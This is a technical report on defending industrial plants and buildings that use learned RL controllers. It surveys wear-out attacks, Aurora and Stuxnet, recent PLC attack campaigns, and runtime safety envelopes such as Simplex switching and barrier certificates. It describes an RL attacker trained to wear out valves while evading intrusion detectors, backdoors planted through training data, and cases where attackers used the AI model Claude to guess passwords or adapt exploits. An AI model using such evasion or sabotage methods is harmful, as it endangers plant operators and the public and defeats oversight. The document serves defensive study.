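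It is hard to know how common rapid switching is in real plants. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes it as a frequent result of applying RL to physical equipment, but Ahmed and colleagues note that most studies of RL in buildings don't measure it. A study could therefore report excellent energy savings from a controller that wears out valves and compressors, which the operator must then pay to replace.

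### The Aurora test and Stuxnet

Attackers can also try to cause this kind of damage. The two best-known cases did not involve learned controllers, but they show how protected equipment can still be damaged.

In the Aurora test of March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. If a breaker reconnects it when it is out of step, the grid forces it back into step, which puts a large stress on the shaft. Opening and closing a breaker are both ordinary commands, but their timing caused the damage.

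Protective relays disconnect generators when voltage or frequency strays too far from normal. Engineers allow small deviations and short delays so that ordinary disturbances don't cause a disconnection. *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) explains that the Aurora attack did its damage within that delay.

A synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step, should have prevented this. Accounts disagree about whether it was working. Zeller, who worked for a relay manufacturer, writes that the test team disabled the check as part of the simulated attack, and that the generator had no vibration limit. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013) denies that anyone disabled it and says existing protection was too slow. Its writers were involved in trials of additional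 protective devices, so both sources had a stake in the question. The public record doesn't settle it, but a plant operator can learn from the two versions that a limit is of little use if an attacker can switch it off or if the damage is done before it acts.

The same damage can happen by accident. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025) reports that a utility's breaker operations damaged chiller motors at a US data center, and that nobody could establish whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

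Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The plant had valves that isolated a centrifuge when it vibrated too much, and others that released excess gas pressure. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an early version of the malware disabled the pressure relief and replayed normal readings to the control logic and the operators. It also monitored the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before causing a catastrophe. A later version changed the rotors' speed, taking them through their resonant speeds. It left the isolation valves working, but these could only isolate a centrifuge that was already vibrating too much.

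Langner concludes that Stuxnet's aim was to shorten the centrifuges' lives without causing an obvious disaster. Centrifuges at Natanz already broke often, so extra breakages would have attracted less attention. It is still unclear how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. It also went beyond normal pressures and speeds, so it is only partly an example of damage caused by commands that stay within limits.

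### Wear-out attacks since 2025

More recently, *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could automate this strategy. Its attacker is an RL system inside the network that connects a PLC to its valves and sensors, trained to wear out the valves and spoil the product without alerting neural networks that detect intrusions. On a liquid-mixing testbed with real industrial hardware, the detectors' recall (the share of attacks they caught) fell by 17 to 28 percent when the attacker had no information about them, and by up to 99.95 percent when it had full information.

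These figures measure how well the attack evaded detection, not how much it shortened the valves' life. The team also left out detectors that check physical rules, which might have done better.

*Targeted Algorithmic Purpose-Driven Cyber Attacks in Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (2025) simulates 500 electric cars that coordinate their charging. An attacker who controlled 50 of them made their charging rates swing in a way that harms batteries. The swings spread to the other 450 cars because each car's plan depended on the others', so an operator who checked only the compromised cars would have missed part of the damage.

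Neither attack targeted a learned controller. The closest evidence comes from Chung and Zhang's voltage-control tests, where one of the attacks caused extra equipment switching as a side effect. An attacker who wanted that switching could presumably cause more of it.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to do damage more slowly. Raising the example motor's starts from 10 a day to 15 might go unnoticed, but the motor would still last 18 years. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that degrading a system without shutting it down requires detailed knowledge of how it behaves. I therefore expect wear-out attacks to be most worrying where machines already run close to their fatigue limits, or where one attacker can reach many machines at once.

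### Limits on changes, run times and starts

The most dependable defense is code outside the learned controller that limits the sequence of commands. The table shows what two such limits guarantee for the motor with 100,000 starts, however badly the controller behaves.

| Rule | Most starts per day | Shortest life | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on/off command every five minutes | 144 | 1.9 years | Little protection |
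| At least 30 minutes on, then 30 minutes off | 24 | 11 years | The motor may run when nobody needs it, or be unavailable when somebody does |
| At most 10 starts a day | 10 | 27 years | The starts may run out before the day ends |

Minimum run times waste energy when the load is small, and an emergency shutdown must always be able to override them. Minimum off times can be dangerous when the load rises suddenly. Wong and colleagues also tested letting the controller switch chillers only once an hour. It sometimes turned both chillers off to save energy, and the building then became too warm.

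A daily budget lets the controller choose when to use its starts, but an attacker or a faulty policy can use them all early in the day. Designers have to decide beforehand what happens when the starts run out. Leaving a chiller that cools servers running and accepting the electricity bill is usually safer. The budget should also cover a rolling 24 hours, because one that resets at midnight would allow 20 starts in the few minutes around midnight. Zeller recommends a similar safeguard for circuit breakers, in which the relay counts the closing commands it receives in a fixed period, delays any beyond a set number and warns of possible unauthorized access.

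A limit on the rate of change works similarly for valves and variable-speed fans. If a valve may move by at most 5 percentage points every five minutes, its total movement can't exceed 14.4 full strokes a day. But opening it fully would take 100 minutes, which may be too slow after a pump fails. The limit also allows the valve to reverse direction at every step, so engineers often add a deadband, which ignores very small changes but slightly reduces precision. They can also block a fan from staying at a resonant speed, which leaves a gap in its operating range.

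A learned controller's inputs should reflect these rules by including the time since the last start and the number of starts left. Without this information, the controller can't predict when a command will work and when it will fail, so it will plan badly.

### Wear terms in the reward

Designers can also penalize the controller for wear during training. Ahmed and colleagues divided a compressor's price of about €2,000 by its 150,000 starts, which gives 1.3 cents per start. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead set the penalty for each start of an air compressor to the energy the compressor would use in one minute at full power. This penalty deters only short stops, because a compressor that idles at half power would save that much energy after two minutes off.

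For continuous commands, the formula should match the kind of wear. Let $\Delta$ be the change in a command from one step to the next, as a fraction of its full range:

| Penalty per change | One change of 1 | Ten changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(1+\lvert\Delta\rvert)$ | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| $\lvert\Delta\rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\Delta^2$ | 1 | 0.1 |

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* considers the first two formulas, and *SCaLE* (2026) uses the third for data-center airflow. The squared penalty suits metal fatigue, where large swings cause most of the damage. It is a poor choice for a valve whose seals wear with every movement, because many small movements add little to the penalty.

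Wear terms can greatly increase energy use. The heat-pump agent that never restarted its compressor used 11 percent more energy than the ordinary controller in the coldest period and 53 percent more in the typical one. Some of the extra energy went to keeping the room more comfortable, not to avoiding restarts. The simulation also understates wear because it counted the compressor as running at any output above 0.1 percent, while real variable-speed machines may need at least 10 to 20 percent. The agent's average output in the typical period was 9.8 percent, so a compressor with such a minimum would have had to switch off some of the time or deliver more heat.

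Penalizing wear does not guarantee that a controller will limit it. The PPO agent was penalized for each start and still switched more often than the ordinary controller. An attacker could also lower the weight of the wear term in a predictive controller, so that term should supplement the hard limits.

### Monitoring the equipment's health

Separate monitoring can detect damage that command limits don't prevent. A counter wired to the motor's switch records every start, whoever commanded it, and vibration sensors can reveal a cracked blade or a worn bearing. The equipment needs calibration, someone has to investigate its alarms, and false alarms can stop a healthy machine.

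The monitor needs its own measurements. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) argues that software that received only Stuxnet's replayed readings could not have detected the attack, while a direct measurement of the motors or their vibration could have. For circuit breakers, Zeller suggests a second relay in a separate location, with a different password and no communication links, so that engineers would have to visit it to change a setting.

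The cause of slow wear is still difficult to determine. *BALLAST* (2026), a defense for industrial control systems, treats gradual degradation as a maintenance matter rather than an attack. This avoids many false alarms but could benefit a patient attacker. Comparing the measured wear with the recorded starts and loads would help show the cause. If a bearing wears out in two years when its recorded use should have worn it out in ten, either the bearing was faulty or the record is wrong.

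Operators can also look for dangerous command sequences before an attacker does. *RISK* (2026) describes an offline audit that searches for manipulations that stay within every permitted bound but leave the plant too little time to recover once someone detects them. Engineers could run a similar search for wear, scoring each sequence by the damage it accumulates, and tighten the run times or budgets wherever they find a damaging one.

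## Whether learned controllers give attackers more to exploit than PLC logic

Attackers can damage machines through conventional automation alone, as Stuxnet did, so an operator considering a learned controller needs to know how much it would add to what attackers can already exploit in the PLCs.

### One plant in two versions

Suppose a chilled-water plant runs on PLCs with fixed logic, and its operators change the setpoints by hand. In a second version of the plant, a learned controller on a separate server reads the sensors and sends new setpoints to the same PLCs every five minutes. The PLCs reject any setpoint outside a range engineers have chosen, such as 6 to 10 °C for the chilled water.

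| Asset | Fixed logic only | With a learned controller | Access needed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes, mostly one loop per reading | Yes, and each reading can affect every setpoint | The sensor or its wiring | One loop drives its machine the wrong way; with a learned controller, several setpoints may go wrong together |
| Control network | Yes | Yes, with one more server on it | A foothold on the network | False commands to equipment and false values on operators' screens |
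| PLC logic | Yes | Yes | A connection to the PLC and sometimes a password | Loss of the limits, alarms and shutdowns programmed there |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Write access to the server | Any sequence of setpoints within the permitted range |
| Training data | No; logs exist but don't affect control | Yes | Write access to the logs or the vendor's copy | A backdoor or bad habits, within the permitted range |
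| Simulator | Sometimes, for training staff | Usually | The developer's computers | A backdoor, or a stolen model on which to rehearse an attack |
| Cloud link | Sometimes, for monitoring | Often, and it may carry setpoints | The provider's account or servers | Bad setpoints at every plant the provider serves |
| Update channel | Yes, for PLC programs and firmware | Yes, and for new models, perhaps daily | The supplier's account or signing key | Loss of the PLC's limits, or a corrupted model |

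A learned controller gives attackers additional targets in its weights, its training data and usually a simulator. Corrupting any of these can cause bad setpoints, but only within the range that the PLCs accept. The worst results come from attacks through the control network and the PLC logic, which the plant has with or without a learned controller. The added risk therefore depends on how easily an attacker can already reach the PLCs, and on whether the permitted range is safe and stays in force.

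### More inputs, suppliers and connections

CISA and partners in the United States and six other countries warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that adding AI to operational technology (OT) makes it more complex and can create new attack surfaces, particularly when the AI opens "internet-exposed attack paths." OT is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and an operator may not know about a device's outside connections if the vendor is not open about the product.

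A learned controller can also have many more routes from a reading to a command. Twelve ordinary loops with one reading each have 12 routes, while the controller of Luo and colleagues has up to 50 × 12 = 600. Engineers can check 12 routes by hand but not 600, especially since the effect of one reading may depend on the others.

Each extra server also runs software that can have ordinary security flaws. AVEVA (2026) disclosed seven vulnerabilities in its Process Optimization product. The worst, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let someone with no password take complete control of the server that runs the plant models. Another let a user with a standard account hide code in project files. AVEVA does not call this product a learned controller or say that it writes setpoints, and it paid for the security test that revealed the flaws. But adding a learned controller to a plant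 that has only PLCs requires adding a similar server.

Faults in a learned controller are also harder to see. The rules in a PLC are explicit enough for software to reconstruct them and check new commands against them. In tests, one such method, *SRLR* (2025), caught nearly all the false commands that attackers injected, and did slightly worse when attackers changed the controller's configuration to something close to normal. A neural network with 50 inputs has no short set of rules to reconstruct. An operator can partly compensate by running a second copy of the network on the same readings and comparing the outputs, which would expose an altered command or altered weights, but not a false reading or a backdoor planted during training.

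### PLCs that obey anyone on the network

The opposing position is that attackers don't need to exploit learned controllers. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals, about the protocols their industrial equipment uses to communicate. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, which summarizes the resulting guide, an attacker on the control network in many plants can impersonate a device, change messages in transit or issue commands without authentication, and nobody will detect it. Many operators use protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks," according to the guide, as quoted by MeriTalk.

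Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than 20 years. Operators told CISA that upgrading a component to a secure version can cost as much as the component did, and they worry that an expired certificate could block a safety message. Because OT devices stay in service so long, the industry will be working around the old protocols for decades, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). CISA's buyers' guide, *Secure by Demand*, says that OT products commonly have insecure default passwords and keep limited logs.

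In a plant like this, an attacker on the control network who wants a valve closed can send it a close command. That is much easier than working out which small errors in 50 readings would lead a learned policy to close it. If the policy can only choose a water temperature between 6 and 10 °C, it may be unable to close the valve at all.

### What an attacker gains with the same access

These two positions are easier to judge when the attacker has the same access in both versions of the plant.

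A learned controller gives almost no extra power over the equipment to an attacker who can already write to the PLCs. Such an attacker may still fail to cause damage. *PLCBench* (2026) gave AI agents write access to PLCs running simple processes, such as tanks with controlled levels and temperatures, and measured whether they could keep a process in a harmful state. Some attempts failed because the control logic and protection counteracted what the agent wrote, but at least one attempt succeeded for each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process.

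Some of the successful attacks depended on gaps in the protection. In one tank, protective logic acted when the level reached a set threshold, but an agent could cause harm by holding the level just below it. In another process, the same kind of protection changed the inlet and drain commands but left the heater as it was. A learned controller that controls the level setpoint could presumably hold the tank at the same harmful level without access to the PLC, if its permitted range extended that far. A narrow range helps only if every value in it is safe to hold for a long time.

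Attackers may gain more from what they can learn about the plant from a learned controller's development materials than from attacking the controller itself. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Kaspersky researchers looked at recent attacks on industrial systems and found most of them clumsy. In the few that reached machinery, the attacker understood it well enough to break it. Developers of a learned controller collect much of this knowledge in one place: years of logs, a list of the plant's limits, and often a simulator. CISA and its partners warn that centralizing operational data lets attackers target the plant more precisely. Someone who stole the simulator could rehearse on it and then attack the PLCs directly, and no limit on the controller's setpoints would prevent that. Attackers can also steal logs and PLC programs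 from plants with fixed logic, but a good simulator predicts how the plant would respond to commands that nobody has tried, which logs can't show.

A learned controller modestly helps an attacker who can falsify only two or three readings. In a plant without one, the false readings mislead the control loops that use them. A learned controller that receives the same readings may also shift the setpoints of machines whose own sensors are working properly, though only within the permitted range.

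The difference is largest for an attacker who has broken into a supplier but has no access to the plant itself. If the plant runs fixed PLC logic and has no outside connection, this attacker can do nothing until the supplier next delivers an update. If a cloud service writes the learned controller's setpoints, the attacker can send bad ones to every plant it serves. But many plants with fixed logic do have outside connections, and some of their operators don't know it. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* describes cellular modems that vendors and integrators had installed at water utilities, sometimes without documenting them.

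The first position is right about suppliers and stolen knowledge of the plant, and the second is largely right about attackers who are already on the control network. If a utility's PLCs are reachable from the internet, removing that exposure is far more urgent than deciding which kind of controller to use.

### Confirmed attacks on PLCs

Attackers have exploited this weakness. In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard targeted Unitronics PLCs, compromising at least 75 devices in the United States and replacing their control programs. The figure comes from the FBI's joint advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which mainly concerns a newer campaign. In that campaign, Iranian-affiliated attackers have disrupted PLCs in the water and energy sectors and in local government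 since at least March 2026. At one site they left the working program in place but added logic that overrode the instructions for safe operation. Their changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without the operators knowing.

In December 2025, attackers compromised control systems in Poland at renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturer, according to a CISA alert posted on Florida International University's website.

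The FBI said that from July 27, 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported that someone had changed the network addresses and passwords of their PLCs, which left operators unable to monitor or control them. Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* reports that the attacks caused flooding and loss of water pressure, and some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water. CISA counted more than 100 US water systems targeted that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. US authorities have not publicly said who was responsible.

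None of this seems to have required much technical novelty. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced the Iranian group's tools and found that the group never used a previously unknown flaw. The PLCs were reachable from the internet.

### No known attack on a learned controller

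A web search covering 2025 and 2026 found no public report of an attack that exploited a learned controller in a plant, building or grid. The search did not include the AI Incident Database or MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks on AI systems, either of which may list such an attack.

In the incidents found, AI was the attacker's tool. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns of attackers who use AI-written scripts to read and write PLC memory. It describes this as reconnaissance and preparation, not confirmed damage, though the OECD's incident monitor lists it as *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026). At one water utility, an attacker had the AI model Claude guess passwords for an interface to the control systems. SecurityWeek reported that every attempt failed and that the security company Dragos found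 no sign that the attacker had reached those systems. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records a case in which security researchers accidentally destroyed hardware while using Claude to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another. The researchers had to guide Claude heavily.

The lack of reported attacks on learned controllers is weak evidence that they are secure, mainly because so few plants use them. If one plant in 1,000 had a learned controller and attackers chose plants at random, 100 attacks would have only about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one such plant. The actual share of plants with learned controllers is unknown.

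Reporting is also patchy. Hackers reportedly took a small British generator offline for four days in July 2026, and nobody has published an account of how they did it. A government source said the site was too small for the mandatory reporting rules. An attack on a learned controller could be much harder to notice than a four-day outage. If it only raised the electricity bill or wore out a compressor early, the operator might blame the weather or the manufacturer and report nothing. Still, the record suggests that attackers have had easier targets, and that could change if operators take their PLCs off the internet while connecting more learned controllers to it.

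### Design choices that decide the answer

Restricting a learned controller to a narrow range of setpoints does more than any other choice to limit what it can do if corrupted, provided the limit is enforced outside the server the attacker has taken over. The PLC is the natural place to enforce it, but the 2026 attackers overrode limits in a PLC, so the PLC's program needs protection too. For the Rockwell PLCs in that campaign, the FBI and its partners recommend turning the physical mode switch to run, which is meant to prevent remote changes to the program.

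Running the controller on a server inside the plant removes the most direct route to it from a compromised supplier. It is also less convenient for the operator, because the vendor can no longer monitor the controller continuously or correct it immediately. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their products can work on site without constant internet access.

**Trusted inputs.** If the controller performs nearly as well with 30 readings as with 50, dropping the other 20 as inputs leaves 360 routes from reading to command instead of 600. Those 20 sensors are still worth keeping to cross-check the other 30.

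CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. The NSA advisory recommends unidirectional gateways, devices that pass data in only one direction, for some of these links. A one-way link works well for a cloud advisory system whose recommendations are entered by a person, but it cannot work for a cloud controller that writes setpoints, because those must travel back into the plant. An operator who wants both closed-loop control and a one-way link has to run the policy on site and send out only the logs for retraining. Someone must then bring in each new model by hand and check its signature, which is reasonable every few months but tiresome for a controller that retrains every day.

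Where setpoints must arrive over a network, the PLC or a gateway in front of it can require a signature on each one. Signing is fast enough for a setpoint that changes every five minutes. Operators often object that it is too slow, and they may be right about some grid protection messages, which must arrive within 3 milliseconds. A gateway also lets an old PLC stay in service, but an attacker on the cable between the two could still forge a setpoint, just as they could in the plant without a learned controller.

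## Runtime safety envelopes and verified backup controllers

A PLC that rejects any chilled-water setpoint outside 6 to 10 °C enforces a simple safety envelope, the set of states and commands that operation must stay within. The limit works the same way whether the learned controller is sound, faulty or under an attacker's control. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which code outside the controller checks its commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. Better checks also consider the plant's current state, and the strongest can switch control to a simpler controller verified in advance. But each improvement depends on more components being correct, such as the sensors and the plant model.

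### Clamping commands

A clamp replaces an out-of-range command with the nearest permitted value. It takes a few lines of PLC code and needs neither sensor readings nor a plant model, so it has few ways to fail.

Its weakness is that it treats each command separately. Suppose the servers in a data hall give off 100 kilowatts of heat, and the air leaving them must not exceed 32 °C. A kilogram of air warms by about 1 °C for every kilojoule it absorbs, so

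$$T_{\text{out}}=T_{\text{supply}}+\frac{100}{f}$$

where $f$ is the airflow in kilograms per second.

| Supply air | Airflow | Air leaving the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 15 kg/s | 26.7 °C |
| 10 °C | 5 kg/s | 30 °C |
| 20 °C | 5 kg/s | 40 °C |

The last row overheats the hall, although each of its two commands is safe in another row. To prevent this with clamps alone, engineers would have to keep the airflow above 8.3 kg/s or the supply air below 12 °C, and either rule would forbid some cheap, safe settings. The clamps would also need new values if the servers' heat rose to 150 kilowatts.

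### Correcting an action to the nearest safe one

A program that checks the commands together can avoid this problem. It predicts the temperature $\hat T$ that the proposed action $u$ would cause. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the program looks for the closest action that would not:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u'}\;\tfrac12\,\|u'-u\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat T(x,u')\le T_{\max}$$

In the example, it would change 20 °C and 5 kg/s to about 18.7 °C and 7.5 kg/s if one degree counts as much as one kilogram per second. Engineers have to choose that weighting. Keeping the change small preserves most of what the policy has learned about saving energy.

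In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested action correction in simulated data centers with a 32 °C limit. Their RL policy learned while it ran the cooling, and it chose a supply temperature and an airflow every 15 minutes. When the only protection was a penalty in the reward, the policy could break the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days, sometimes by more than 15 °C. Compared with this penalty, action correction cut violations by 99 percent in a data center with chilled water and by 94.5 percent in one where refrigerant cools the air directly.

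The corrections depended on accurate temperature predictions. A neural network trained on logs from normal operation predicted unsafe temperatures badly because the logs contained no overheating. Collecting better training data would have required overheating a data center. An equation based on conservation of energy, fitted to the same logs, had an average error below 0.9 °C even for unsafe states.

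The team also ran a test with a recorded load from 4,000 real servers:

| Protection | Average power | Violations | Three quarters of violations were below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 7.1 °C |
| Correction, assuming a steady load | 81.3 kW | 42 | 1.3 °C |
| Correction, assuming the fastest past rise in load | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.7 °C |

The most cautious correction used about 3 percent more power than the penalty approach, but 26 percent less than a conventional controller. The program allowed any action with a predicted temperature up to 32 °C, so a small prediction error could cause a violation. A margin of one degree would probably have prevented most of the remaining 18 violations.

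Real data halls also have hot and cold spots. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), an extended study, used a simplified airflow model to predict temperatures at several points in a simulated hall with 299 servers. There were a few temperature violations with a linear version of the model and almost none with a nonlinear version, while the data center used about 14 percent less power than under PID control. The researchers doubt that any such method can guarantee zero violations, because server load is partly random. They suggest adding a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when the temperature nears the limit.

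Action correction also fails if the plant is already in a state from which every available action leads past the limit.

### Safe states that are already too late

A state is safe if the plant is within its limits, and unsafe otherwise. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller, a simpler one that engineers have verified, could take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller just brakes. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 4 meters per second and a deceleration of 2 meters per second squared, that is 4 meters. A rover heading toward a wall 3 meters away at that speed is therefore in a safe state, but not a recoverable one.

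For a set of unsafe states $\mathcal U$ and a baseline controller $\beta$, the recoverable region $\mathcal R$ is the largest set that satisfies

$$s\in\mathcal R\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal R,\qquad \mathcal R\cap\mathcal U=\varnothing$$

Once the plant is in $\mathcal R$, the baseline controller keeps it there, and $\mathcal R$ contains no unsafe state.

In the data hall, suppose the temperature can rise by at most 0.4 °C a minute, and the baseline controller needs five minutes to stop a rise. At 31 °C the hall is safe, but it could reach 33 °C before the extra cooling takes effect. The highest recoverable temperature is 32 − 5 × 0.4 = 30 °C. If the software checks the temperature once a minute, it has to act another 0.4 °C earlier:

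$$T_{\text{switch}}=32-0.4\times(1+5)=29.6\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

If the sensor may read 1 °C too low, the switch has to come at 28.6 °C.

These margins increase energy use because they keep the learned controller from using the warmest settings. A baseline controller that took effect in two minutes would raise the switching temperature from 29.6 to 30.8 °C. A clamp on minimum airflow would do the same if it halved the worst possible rise, so clamping remains useful alongside stronger protection.

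### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, implements this idea. The learned controller normally runs the plant. Before each command takes effect, a decision module checks whether the plant could leave the recoverable region, and if so, switches control to the baseline controller. In the traditional design, the baseline controller then stays in charge. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the learned controller, and retrained it while the baseline controller was running the plant.

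Some systems described as Simplex switch too late. Wang and colleagues included one in their comparison that turned the cooling to maximum only after the temperature had passed 32 °C, and it had hundreds of violations in 50 days. In the data-hall example, the same rule could let the temperature reach 34.4 °C. The comparison is a good argument against late switching, but it provides little evidence about a Simplex design that switches at the right time.

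### Barrier certificates

With one temperature, simple arithmetic gives the switching point. Many plants have several quantities that affect one another, and engineers then need a more general way to prove that the baseline controller can recover. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ of the plant's state that satisfies two conditions:

$$h(x)<0\;\;\text{for every unsafe }x,\qquad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\beta(x))+\sigma(h(x))\ge 0$$

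Here $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. The second condition means that if $h$ is positive when the baseline controller takes over, $h$ can't fall below zero while that controller is running, so the plant never becomes unsafe.

A certificate for the data hall is $h=32-T-0.4\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of minutes until the baseline controller's cooling takes effect. While the learned controller is running, $\tau$ is 5 and $h$ equals $30-T$. After the switch, $\tau$ falls by one each minute, which adds 0.4 to $h$. The rising temperature subtracts at most 0.4 over the same minute, so $h$ can't decrease.

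Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rules from the certificate. The forward switching condition, which gives control to the baseline controller, is

$$\hat h(x,u)-\lambda(u)\le 0$$

where $\hat h$ is the predicted value of $h$ one time step after the proposed command $u$, and $\lambda$ is the largest possible error in that prediction. Control also switches if the state might leave the range for which $\lambda$ is valid. Applied to the data hall, the rule gives $30-T-0.4\le 0$, which is the same 29.6 °C as before.

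The reverse switching condition returns control to the learned controller:

$$h(x)\ge m\,\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

Here $\eta$ is the length of a time step. The condition holds when $h$, changing at its present rate, would take at least $m$ steps to reach zero. The state must also be well inside its permitted range. This rule is an estimate, but a poor estimate doesn't endanger the plant, because the forward check still runs at every step.

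### A test on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues applied the method to a microgrid, a small power network with its own generation that can run with or without the main grid. The microgrid had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained with RL controlled the voltage at the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The baseline was a droop controller, a standard proportional controller that lets voltage and frequency vary slightly as the load changes. The team used a high-fidelity real-time simulator, with a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

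In the simplest of three configurations, the neural controller brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the droop controller. To test whether the system switched to the backup controller too early, the team replaced the neural controller with one that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the system switched about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit, when the voltage was less than half a percent below that limit. Switching this late lets the learned controller use most of the permitted range.

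The researchers then attacked the neural controller with small changes to its inputs. Attacks from 100,000 starting states produced an unsafe command in 8, 6 and 5 cases in the three configurations. All 19 cases broke the voltage limit when the neural controller ran alone, but none did when the switch was active. The neural controller regained control each time, after an average of 7 to 19 steps depending on the configuration and $m$. Retraining it during these pauses removed all 19 failures when $m$ was 3 or 4, although this is weak evidence that it would withstand new attacks.

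The safety claim comes from a proof, so the small number of attacks matters less than it would in an ordinary test. The experiment mainly confirms that the software carried out the proven rule correctly. But the proof assumes a known plant model without noise. Voltages in the simulator differed from the model's by up to 0.21 percent, and the proof doesn't cover that difference.

### Larger recoverable regions

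If engineers can certify only a small recoverable region, the system switches to the baseline controller early and loses much of the benefit of the learned one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged the region in two ways for a robot that had to stay within 1 meter of a path. They calculated a separate region for each range of path curvature, and during operation the robot accounted for only the curvatures it could meet while recovering. They also gave it two baseline controllers, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that usually recovered sooner.

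In 1,000 simulated runs, the pair let the robot drift 0.44 meters from the path on average before switching, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 meters for the two controllers separately. The robot stayed within 1 meter of the path in all of these runs. The gain is modest, but the method takes little computing time during operation, averaging about 0.03 milliseconds per decision on the real robot.

A data center could likewise have separate regions for different server loads, with a higher switching temperature when the servers produce less heat. The main obstacle may be computing these regions in advance. This took about 100 minutes for each baseline controller on the robot, whose state had only two variables. A cooling plant's state may have dozens, and the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

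*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks safety while the plant runs, instead of certifying a safe region in advance. At each step, an unverified planner takes the learned controller's command and adds a sequence of commands that should bring the plant to a state where it can stay safe. A decision module simulates the whole sequence, allowing for disturbances. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed. As long as the first stored sequence is safe and the checks are correct, the module always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the controller and planner do.

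This design would let an MPC act as the planner, even though an MPC's safety is hard to prove in advance. Every sequence has to end in a condition the plant can hold indefinitely. A car can stop at the roadside, but a data center has to keep cooling, so its sequences might end with the chillers and fans at full power. The checks also need an accurate plant model and enough computing time.

### Preventing repeated switching

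Near the edge of the recoverable region, small fluctuations can turn a safety correction on and off repeatedly. Engineers call this chattering, and Jäger and colleagues note that it wears out actuators. If a data hall switches to its backup controller and back at the same temperature, 29.6 °C, fluctuations of 0.1 °C could make it change controllers every minute.

The usual remedy is to return control at a lower threshold, such as 27 °C. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a balancing pendulum, using an instability index that is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of the certified region. The baseline controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when it fell to 0.1. The best gap between the two thresholds depends on the plant. Jäger and colleagues tried return thresholds at 80, 90 and 100 percent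 of an inner target region and found no consistent difference, probably because that region was already well inside the switching boundary.

Requiring the baseline controller to keep control for a minimum time after each switch also limits how often an attacker can force a switch by manipulating the learned controller. With a one-hour minimum, the attacker can cause at most 24 switches to the baseline a day. This requirement uses some extra energy but doesn't reduce safety.

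Limits on starts and run times can conflict with the switch to the baseline controller. If a chiller must stay off for 30 minutes after it stops, the baseline controller may be unable to start it in an emergency. Engineers can exempt the baseline controller from that rule, or include the time since the last stop when they calculate which states are recoverable.

### When the learned controller is hostile

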